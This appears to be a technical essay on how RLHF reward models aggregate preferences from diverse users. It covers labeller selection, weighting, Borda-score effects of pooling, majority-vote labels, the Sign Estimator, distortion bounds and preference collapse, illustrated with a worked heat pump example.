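Statisticians have studied this effect in mixed logistic models, which predict yes-or-no outcomes for people in clusters such as hospitals. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation that Zeger, Liang and Albert published in 1988. In terms of rewards, it is

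population logit ≈ m / √(1 + c²s²), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588,

where m is the mean reward difference and s is its standard deviation across users. The formula works because σ(z) is close to Φ(cz), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging Φ over a normal distribution gives Φ again, with its argument divided by the square root. With m = 1 and s = 2, the population logit is about 0.65 and the probability is 0.66, close to the exact 0.65.

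Pavlou and colleagues measured the error from using the typical cluster to predict for the population. They simulated patients in 100 medical centres and fitted a model to samples from 20 of them. In the most strongly clustered case, differences between centres accounted for 30% of the unexplained variation. Setting the centre's effect to its mean gave a calibration slope of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, so the predicted logits were spread too widely and needed to shrink by about a fifth. Averaging the predictions over the distribution of centres gave a slope of 0.98. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, differences between users account for 55% of the unexplained variation, so the error would be larger.

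The attenuation formula never changes which of two responses wins, because dividing by a positive number keeps the sign, but it can change the ranking of several responses. Suppose response A's reward exceeds a comparator's by 0.8 for every user, while response B's exceeds it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across users. The typical user gives B the higher reward, but a random user picks A over the comparator more often (69% of the time, versus 65% for B). Using the typical user's reward therefore favours divisive responses more than using the population's choices would.

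The formula also assumes a normal distribution. Across the two heat pump groups, the difference has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.3, so the formula predicts that 43% of choices favour the brief answer. The true figure is 52%. When users fall into separate groups, a developer should average the predictions over the groups instead of using the formula.

### The people behind the average

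Every average so far has been over the labellers. Barreto and colleagues point out that training without identifiers amounts to "postulating a single user" with the average preference, and that this average is a good target only if the labellers represent the intended users. Developers have chosen their labellers for different reasons.

OpenAI's researchers selected the labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, partly for agreeing with them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time usually failed the screening. The researchers also scored applicants' answers to sensitive prompts, wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

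Such screening changes the assumed user before training starts. Suppose the designers of a heat pump assistant like brief answers and reject applicants who nearly always choose detailed ones. Only the majority group remains in the pool, and the mean reward difference rises from −0.5 to +1. A user-conditioned model trained on that pool can't recover the minority's preferences, because it has no input that represents them.

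In a project from the same year, which Coyne also discusses, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They removed a few for very poor work but did not filter by agreement. So the average still came from a selected group, people who were good at writing interesting conversations.

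PRISM, the international dataset behind the PEBS experiment, draws on a much broader pool of people. According to Li and colleagues, it contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants, along with their backgrounds and stated preferences. That is about five conversations per person, which is enough to show that people differ but provides little data for learning any one person's taste. Gârbacea argues that preference datasets in general still over-represent English-speaking, Western and educated people, and that labels from a few thousand participants shape models used by billions.

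A developer who knows the makeup of both the pool and the intended users can correct some of the imbalance with weights. Each group's labels get a weight equal to its share of the intended users divided by its share of the labels. If the two heat pump groups are equally common among the intended users, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 30% to 50%, and the brief answer's share of choices falls from 52% to 37%. Weighting can't help a group that supplied no labels, and it assumes that the group members who labeled are like those who did not.

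A model with a user input lets the developer set these weights after training. *Jury learning*, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, predicts the response of every annotator in a dataset and lets the person using it choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportions. The method classifies text, such as toxic comments, but a developer could choose a jury the same way to produce a reward, and could change the jury without collecting new labels.

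### People who give more labels

Pooling gives every label equal weight, so someone who gives 1,000 labels has 100 times the influence of someone who gives ten. In the summary comparisons that Li and colleagues used, the ten most active labellers supplied an average of about 2,330 training comparisons each (23,299 in total), while the next thirty supplied about 492 each (14,766 in total).

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined eight text datasets in which annotators disagree. In four of them, a small group produced most of the labels. In one of those four, 1,059 annotators judged which of two texts was funnier, so a pool can look broad while mostly reflecting a few people's sense of humour. In another of the eight, a sentiment dataset, each annotator labelled a similar number of examples.

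Small differences in how often users label can reverse a close result. In the heat pump example, the brief answer gets 51.7% of the labels if everyone labels equally often. If each minority user gives 12% more labels than each majority user, the brief answer's share drops just below 50% and the pooled reward favours the detailed answer. People with strong preferences may well be more willing to give feedback, in which case the labels over-represent them even if the pool of people is balanced.

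Pavlou and colleagues discuss the statistical version of this problem, "informative cluster size", in which the size of a cluster is related to its outcomes. They suggest adding cluster size to the model as a predictor. For a preference model, this would mean giving it the number of labels each labeller provided. The developer would still have to choose what number to enter for the assumed user, but the choice would be explicit.

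A more direct correction is to divide each label's weight by the number of labels its author gave, so that every person has the same total weight. In Personalized RLHF, a developer could apply these weights only to the generic term of the loss and keep every label at full weight in the personal terms. The mean embedding needs no correction because it counts every user once, though the embedding of someone with very few labels may contain little information about that person.

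The same effect appears with groups. Of the 1.37 million training pairs that Kumar and colleagues collected from Reddit, 52% came from forums about gender and sexuality and 2% from forums about history. If a developer dropped the forum names and fitted one reward to all the pairs, the gender and sexuality forums would have about 25 times as much weight as the history forums in what the model learned about answers in general. The researchers limited each thread to five pairs, which stops one popular thread from dominating. A limit on labels per person would likewise stop one person from dominating.

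Recruiting more people also gives a more accurate average than collecting more labels from the same people. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, even if each gives only one label, but it stays above zero if the same raters just give more labels.

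Suppose we estimate how often users choose the shorter answer, and their individual rates have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 10,000 labels from ten people, the standard error is about 9.5 points. With the same number of labels from 1,000 people, ten each, it is about 1 point. However, having few labels per person makes it harder to learn individual preferences, so the best dataset for training a single reward differs from the best one for training personal rewards.

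### Mistakes and disagreements

A labeller may disagree with everyone else by mistake or because they want something different. Developers have good reason to remove mistakes, but if the same process also removes differences in values, it changes whose preferences the reward represents.

Deng and colleagues note that there is no easy way to tell which kind a given label is. The datasets they collected rely on quality checks made during labelling. CommitmentBank, a dataset about what a text implies, used control questions with clear answers to screen out annotators who got them wrong. Such questions test attention rather than taste, whereas screening questions about style would remove people whose taste differs from the designers'.

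Asking someone the same question more than once provides another check. If their choice keeps changing, they are probably inattentive or nearly indifferent, but if they make the same unusual choice every time, they probably have a reason for it.

A labeller can be consistently wrong, though. A labeller who mistakenly believes that a drug dose is safe will approve it every time. Given that labeller's identifier, a good preference model predicts the mistake as accurately as it predicts a taste for short answers. For factual questions, the developer needs to know which response is correct, and predicting any one user's choice more accurately doesn't provide that.

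Agreement between labellers has the same limitation. Coyne argues that it is a useful measure when the labels are meant to match a standard, such as a fact or the designers' judgment. When the labels are meant to show how a population's preferences vary, low agreement may accurately reflect that variation. Removing the labellers who disagree would then make the data look cleaner but describe the population less accurately.

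### Whose preferences should count

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something independent of the designers, which can be a fact or a community's views. Under *authority*, their choices carry weight because the labellers represent the public, and the designers have a reason to follow those choices even when they disagree.

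Each role implies a different assumed user. The last column of this table applies the distinction to a user-conditioned preference model.

| Role | Who should label | What disagreement indicates | Suitable user input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Error | A designer's own identifier |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually error | Experts on the subject |
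| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Variation in the community | A sample of users, weighted to match the community |
| Authority | A random, representative group | A dispute to settle fairly | A representative jury with an agreed voting rule |

The wording of the question also affects the role. In Coyne's examples, asking which response best fits company policy suggests extension, asking whether most people would find a response offensive suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it suggests authority. The same person might answer these three questions differently. A user's identifier therefore doesn't fully determine whose preferences the reward reflects, because the user may have been estimating someone else's.

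Many real instructions leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told whether to apply their own standards, the company's or the public's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness produces labels that mix several standards and that it may partly explain why labellers often disagree.

Some combinations of labellers' roles are inconsistent. Labellers can't represent the public independently if the designers select them for agreement and overrule them when they dissent. A company that describes such a process as public input may appear to have shared responsibility for its model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control. The roles of evidence and authority are more compatible. Coyne compares this combination to a jury, whose verdict deserves respect both because it is likely to be right and because its members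 are randomly selected citizens.

The case for extension is that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak and remain clearly responsible for any harm. The objection is that a few designers decide how a system behaves for everyone. Authority avoids this objection only if the labellers are a random, representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Labelling by a typical crowdworker pool meets neither condition.

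If authority is the right role, the developer still needs a voting rule. Majority rule would choose the brief answer about heat pumps by 70 to 30. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some. A preference for detailed answers is likely to persist from one prompt to the next, so the same 30% could lose almost every time. Gârbacea adds that someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once.

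Gârbacea concludes that developers should stop assuming a single user and train models on individual preferences. One objection is that common behaviour is valuable because auditors and regulators can't easily hold a developer to account if everyone gets a different model. Gârbacea replies that personalisation can have limits. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties should be the same for everyone, while tone, length and format can vary, and value-laden topics need safeguards. A developer who accepts this division could use a scalar reward for the universal qualities and a user-conditioned reward for the others.

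Coyne also recommends treating qualities separately, but would not always let the user decide. Designers can reasonably follow their own preferences on style, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. Judgments about offensiveness should draw on evidence about community standards, and judgments about medical dosages should draw on factual evidence. Coyne would give a representative public authority over politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer.

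A user-conditioned model allows this within one system, because the developer can condition on experts when scoring accuracy and on a weighted sample of the public when scoring offensiveness. To add the scores into one reward, someone has to choose a weight for each quality. Coyne treats that choice as a further question of the same kind, whose answer would again differ under extension, evidence and authority.

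## What averaging over users computes

Once a developer has decided which users count, and how much, there are three natural things to average over them: their rewards, their choice probabilities or their votes. In the heat pump example, the choice matters:

| What the developer averages | Calculation | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (brief minus detailed) | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) | −0.5 | Detailed |
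| Probabilities of choosing brief | 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 | 0.517 | Brief |
| Votes | 70% against 30% | 70% for brief | Brief |

Standard RLHF uses the second average, so the pooled reward is 0.07 higher for the brief answer. How consistently a user prefers one answer has no effect on an average of votes, a bounded effect on an average of probabilities, and an unbounded effect on an average of rewards.

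The answer that most users prefer can also receive a minority of the labels. If the majority's reward difference were +0.5 instead of +1, 70% of users would still prefer the brief answer, but it would receive only 44% of the labels.

### The pooled reward and the Borda score

With two responses, the pooled reward reproduces the average probability exactly, but with three or more it usually can't, because an average of several users' logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled reward instead ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random user prefers it to a random comparator.

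The theorem covers an idealised case with a single prompt and so many labels that their frequencies equal the true probabilities. It also assumes that labellers compare uniformly random pairs of responses and that the reward model can give each response any score.

The proof is short, and it also works if the comparators z come from some other distribution D. Write P(y over z) for the probability that a random user prefers y to z. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

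average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z),

with both averages over z drawn from D. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)). Every response has the same f, and f rises with t because each σ(t − r(z)) does. So the response with the higher reward always has the higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores so that a finite fit always exists. With uniform pairs, the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side. The left-hand side still rises with r(y), so the ranking doesn't change.

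Their theorem covers any "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's inputs. In one Anthropic dataset, for example, some labels favour the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A user identifier wouldn't separate the two if the same person had given both kinds of label.

### Compromise answers

Borda scores favour responses that many users find acceptable. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user, who assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

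| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean reward but narrowly the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but a developer might reasonably want the medium summary, because each of the others gets the lowest possible reward from two thirds of users.

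The compromise is harder to defend when the minority needs something the majority can easily do without. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooling all users' feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but leaves the poorer ones without information they need to afford college.

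Shirali and colleagues defend the mean reward with a proof about rules that score each response using only users' rewards for that response. Such a rule must be a weighted sum if it is to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choice data. This excludes maximin, whose result changes with the arbitrary zero points of users' rewards. The proof doesn't cover Borda scores, which also depend on the rewards of other responses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use Harsanyi's theorem to justify the weighted sum, and observe that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine preferences.

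### When the comparators decide the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so adding a response can change the order of the others. Let A be a detailed answer about heat pumps, B a brief one, and C the same as B but with a rambling introduction. Suppose 55% of users rank them A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, and that users always choose the response they rank higher.

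With only A and B in the data, A wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Adding C gives:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B now has the highest average, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If all pairs are equally common, the pooled rewards are 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. These rewards imply that a random user picks A over B 37% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the comparators.

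Under disagreement, this can happen even when every user's choices follow Bradley–Terry. Shirali and colleagues give two equally common types of user these rewards:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The mean reward favours y₂ regardless of the comparators. The Borda score favours y₂ if y₃ makes up 2% of the comparators, but favours y₁ if y₃ makes up 4%.

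To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, with political groups as the user types. In 306 questions (20%), changing the distribution of comparators from uniform could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could alter the top option. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the comparators' probability between options was enough. Reversals therefore don't require contrived preferences, but these figures don't estimate how often they occur in RLHF, because survey options differ from sampled responses and the analysis searched for distributions that would change the result.

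Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, which makes comparator effects more likely. Suppose a developer samples 20 responses to the heat pump question. If one is a version of C and the rest are versions of A or B, C makes up 5% of the comparators and A wins. If three are versions of C, its share is 15% and B wins. The number of versions depends on which answers the model tends to produce, not on what users want.

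Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that treats each response as a point in a space, such as a text embedding space, and gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The method multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by both responses' weights. With a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards of the other responses, and the duplicate gets nearly the same reward as the original.

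The guarantee assumes that choice probabilities change gradually as responses change. That assumption fails if users always notice C's rambling introduction and choose B over C. If they hardly noticed it, B would win only about half its comparisons with C, and A would stay ahead. The developer still has to choose the embedding, which determines which responses count as similar.

### Majority-vote labels

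Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to these majority labels gives a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the 55/45 example, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so A wins. Adding more versions of C doesn't change that.

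Copeland's rule ignores the size of every majority. A response that wins each contest by 51% to 49% ranks above one that loses a single contest by that margin and wins all the others unanimously. The consistent labels also push the rewards apart without limit, as they do for a single user who never contradicts themselves.

This result assumes that each vote matches the population's majority. A small panel's vote only moves the average probability further from 50%. A single label favours the brief heat pump answer 51.7% of the time, and a majority of three does so 52.6% of the time. The vote would need about 2,300 labels on that one pair to favour the brief answer 95% of the time.

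Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scoring also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 55/45 example, if all of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 72.5% to 45% while A's stays at 55%, so A wins.

With a mean reward, users can gain influence by exaggerating the strength of their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting removes this incentive when the system makes each deployed decision by a separate majority vote between two options. The proof assumes that users' rewards are linear in known features, and it doesn't extend to choosing among many responses at once.

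### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

In the Borda theorem, each response has its own score, whereas a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that sharing parameters can make the pooled reward reverse even a unanimous preference. The first proof covers rewards that are linear in fixed features, and a later one covers richer models.

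A small case shows how this happens. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and accuracy. Every user likes accuracy a little, with a weight of 0.1. Length matters more to all of them, but 60% like it (a weight of 1) and 40% dislike it (−1). They always choose the response they value more, and the data contain three equally common pairs:

| First response compared with the second | Share choosing the first |
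|---|---|
| 4 units longer, equally accurate | 60% |
| 1 unit longer, 3 units less accurate | 60% |
| Equally long, 0.2 units more accurate | 100% |

The best-fitting weights are 0.110 for length and −0.052 for accuracy, so the pooled reward ranks the third pair against everyone's preference. In the first pair, users choose the response that is 4 units longer only 60% of the time, which keeps the length weight small. In the second, they choose the longer response just as often although it is only 1 unit longer, and the reward can match that rate only if accuracy has a negative weight. The third pair is evidence against a negative weight, but its two responses are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss.

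The mean reward would get this pair right. It gives accuracy a weight of 0.1, because every user does.

### Decisive users and the Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the Sign Estimator to recover the mean reward's ranking from anonymous labels. They first analyse pooling, assuming that rewards are linear in a set of features, that each user has their own feature weights, and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed around zero. Under these assumptions, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of the users' weights. Each user counts in that average according to the variance of their choices, P(1 − P), averaged over pairs.

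Decisive users have low variance, so pooling gives them less influence than the mean reward does. On the heat pump pair, the variance is 0.197 for a user in the majority and 0.018 for one in the minority.

Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, very decisive users keep their influence when users are pooled, but that influence is capped, much as if each had one vote. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a user with a weight of 1 contributes 0.21 to the average and a user with a weight of 10 contributes 0.39. As the weight keeps growing, the contribution approaches 0.40. Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, pooling ignores the most decisive users, which is a stronger claim than their formula implies.

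The Sign Estimator replaces the cross-entropy loss with a count of the labels that disagree with the reward's ranking. Cross-entropy depends on both the size and the direction of the reward gap, but the count depends only on the direction. For each pair, the count is therefore lowest when the higher reward goes to the response that received more than half the labels.

This recovers the mean reward's ranking if users are symmetric around the mean, so that every deviation from it is as common as its opposite. Suppose the mean reward difference between two responses is t. For every user at t + e there is then another at t − e, and

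σ(t + e) + σ(t − e) > 1 exactly when t > 0.

The response with the higher mean reward therefore gets more than half the labels on every pair. The assumption holds for the normal distributions economists commonly use to model differences in taste.

Pooling can rank responses wrongly even when users' preferences are distributed symmetrically. In an example from the previous section, response A's reward exceeded a comparator's by 0.8 for every user, while B's exceeded it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A beat the comparator more often than B did, so a pooled reward fitted mostly to such comparisons scores A higher. But B beats A in 53% of direct comparisons, and the Sign Estimator can use these to rank B first, in agreement with the mean reward.

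The Sign Estimator can't recover the mean reward in the heat pump example, where users are not symmetric. The brief answer gets 51.7% of the labels, so the estimator chooses it, just as pooling does. The same happens in the two-group example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise pooling.

The experiments used simulated personas calibrated to real people, without making the personas symmetric. The learned reward disagreed with the population's mean preferences in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. The angle between the estimated and true mean weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is a clear improvement but still a large error. The proven bound on the method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

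### What repeated labels reveal

No method can recover the mean reward from anonymous labels without an assumption such as symmetry. Suppose every user had the same reward difference of +0.07 between the two heat pump answers. The brief answer would get 51.7% of the labels, the same share as with the 70/30 split, but the mean reward difference would be +0.07 instead of −0.5. With one label per person, the two populations can't be distinguished even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any continuous model of choice.

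An identifier helps by showing which labels came from the same person. If everyone labels the heat pump pair twice, independently, 71% of people in the 70/30 population repeat their choice, compared with 50% in the uniform population.

Two labels per person are enough to tell these two populations apart, but not to find the mean reward in general. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many are. They study rankings of AI models, but the same mathematics applies to responses. One of their methods relies on a series for the logit:

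ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, where q = 1 − p.

If a user picks the first response in W of d independent labels, the method estimates the logit as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. On average, this equals the first d terms of the series exactly. For the heat pump answers, averaging over both groups gives:

| Labels of the pair per user | Expected estimate of the mean reward difference |
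|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.04 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
| 20 | −0.27 |
| No limit | −0.5 |

With fewer than five labels per user, the estimate favours the brief answer, however many users there are.

The error from cutting the series short falls exponentially with the number of labels. Aiyer and Shao therefore find that the number of labels needed per user grows only with ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in mean utility between two alternatives. They prove that no method can improve on this rate. Fitting a bounded reward to each user and averaging the results requires a number of labels per user that grows with 1/Δ², because cutting off extreme estimates biases the average. A randomised version of the series method usually uses few repetitions and occasionally many, so the average number per user stays constant.

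These results assume that each user's choices follow Bradley–Terry with the same known amount of noise, that utilities lie in a fixed range and that repeated choices are independent. Real data rarely meet these assumptions. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from the evaluation site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. People who see the same pair again may also remember their first answer.

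Additional assumptions or data can reduce the number of comparisons needed from each person. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, when rewards are linear and further conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of user types. They also note that the time a labeller takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

Shirali and colleagues propose using two linked labels per person to correct the average probability for disagreement:

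average of σ(difference) ≈ σ(mean difference) + ½ σ″(mean difference) × variance across users.

In the heat pump example, the right-hand side is 0.529, close to the true 0.517, while the first term alone gives 0.378. But the variance has to be estimated from the labels. Evaluated at the true mean, the estimator would give a variance of 1.9 instead of 5.25, because it assumes that probabilities vary linearly with rewards and so greatly understates the distance to a user at −4. The correction is safer when users differ only moderately.

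With a label from every user type on every pair, an exact method exists. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. If there are n equally common types whose choices follow Bradley–Terry, then

P(all choose y) / P(all choose y′) = exp(n × mean reward difference),

because multiplying the types' odds adds their logits. The unanimous labels therefore reveal the mean reward, but they can be extremely rare. A panel of seven majority users and three minority users would agree about the heat pump answers roughly once in 10,000 times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the best policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

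An experiment tested this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated user types who liked different response lengths. It resampled each pair's labels until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. These unanimous labels raised the learned reward's agreement with the true mean reward from 89.6% to 93.9%.

They recommend instead fitting a reward for each user type and then averaging the rewards, which uses all the labels. A user-conditioned preference model makes this possible if it has enough labels per person to learn how people differ. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) also fit individual rewards before combining them, and they group similar users when individuals have supplied too little data (*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*). The developer then has to choose explicitly how to combine the rewards, and need not use a simple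 average. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the weighted mean reward while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Even when anonymous labels can't identify the response that is best on average, a developer may want to know how bad the chosen response can be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response y, and assume that the user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))).

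The parameter β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A user chooses a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0 with log-odds β, which means 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4. The model assumes that every user has the same β, so it avoids the problem of comparing units of utility across users.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

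(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this limit exactly. Without a KL penalty, the pooled reward's distortion is at most the square of this number:

| β | Nash learning | Pooled reward, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At β = 4, Nash learning is thus guaranteed at least 48% of the best average utility, and the pooled reward at least 23%. The pooled reward may do better than its bound, but for large β, the best average utility in its worst case is at least about β times what it achieves, twice the worst-case ratio for Nash learning.

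Every method is limited because some populations produce labels that carry no information. Suppose β = 4 and 17% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 83% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Labels then split evenly on every pair, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other.

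Nash learning reaches the limit because its policy at least ties with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A tie bounds the difference in welfare because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the possible range of utilities. The bound for the pooled reward is squared because its proof must use this argument twice.

Limiting how far the policy may move from the base policy can make pooling much worse. Suppose β = 10 and nearly all the comparisons are against a response c. 0.02% of users value b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Then b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher pooled reward than a, although a's average utility is 500 times higher. If the base policy almost never writes c, the limit keeps c rare after training too, and the trained policy mostly writes b instead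 of a.

In cases like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Nash learning's guarantee holds for any base policy and any limit on the KL divergence.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the distribution of responses that labellers compare and the distribution of responses from the base policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch for rewards clipped to a fixed range, and in the subtitle they describe RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". A developer can reduce the mismatch by having labellers compare responses sampled from the base policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions are the same.

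Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't improve the worst case for pooling or Nash learning, because neither method uses information about which labels came from the same person. Knowing which groups people belong to can help, even with one comparison per person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that takes a user's groups as an input. The policy's distortion approaches Nash learning's limit within every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

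The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things, and the distortion approaches 1 if they share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to choose. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. To get this benefit, the policy must receive the user's groups as input when it responds.

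## What the trained policy does, and what changes if it knows the user

A reward affects people only through the policy that training produces. Suppose the base policy answers half of all heat pump questions briefly and the other half in detail. The optimal policy then writes the brief answer with probability σ(g/τ), where g is the brief answer's reward minus the detailed answer's and τ is the KL weight:

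| Reward used in training | g | Brief answers at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.1 | At τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority user's | +1 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| A minority user's | −4 | 1.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Mean reward | −0.5 | 38% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Pooled reward | +0.07 | 52% | 67% | 99.9% |

At τ = 1, a policy trained on one user's reward writes the brief answer exactly as often as that user would choose it. Lowering τ optimises the reward harder and exaggerates the preference. A majority user would pick the detailed answer 27% of the time, but at τ = 0.1 the policy writes it about once in 22,000 responses.

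The mean reward and the pooled reward come from the same users but favour opposite answers. At τ = 0.1, the policy trained on the mean reward gives 70% of users the answer they like less almost every time, while the policy trained on the pooled reward still produces a mixture of the two answers. At τ = 0.01, the pooled-reward policy nearly always writes the brief answer, although only 51.7% of the labels favour it.

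Small gaps grow like this because, when the base policy gives both answers equal probability, dividing τ by ten raises the odds to the tenth power. The pooled reward's odds of 1.07 to 1 become about 2 to 1 at τ = 0.1 and about 950 to 1 at τ = 0.01. Lowering τ also amplifies errors in the reward. If a developer fits the pooled reward to 1,000 labels on this pair alone, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, nearly as large as the gap itself. At τ = 0.1, underestimating the gap by that much lowers the share of brief answers to 51%, and overestimating it by that much raises the share to 79%.

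Barreto and colleagues describe the options for a policy that doesn't know the user. If 51% of people prefer one answer, always giving that answer fails the other 49% every time. Sampling each answer in proportion to its popularity fails everyone about half the time. They compare this with a game in which the player learns who the judge is before choosing a response. For the heat pump answers, the best strategy pleases the judge 51.7% of the time without that knowledge and 80.6% of the time with it. No scalar reward can raise the 51.7% figure, however the developer combines the users' preferences.

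### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty, which pulls the trained policy toward the base policy. If the base policy writes the brief answer 90% of the time, the trained policy writes it 91% of the time at τ = 1 and 95% at τ = 0.1, even though the pooled reward is almost the same for both answers.

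Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, the average of −ln π(y). The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)) and no longer depends on the base policy. With two answers and the pooled reward, this policy writes the brief one 51.7% of the time, which matches the labels. Removing the base policy also removes what kept the text fluent, so in practice they use a conditional version designed for natural language. In experiments with OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, this version improved their measure of alignment with human preferences by 29% to 41% over standard RLHF.

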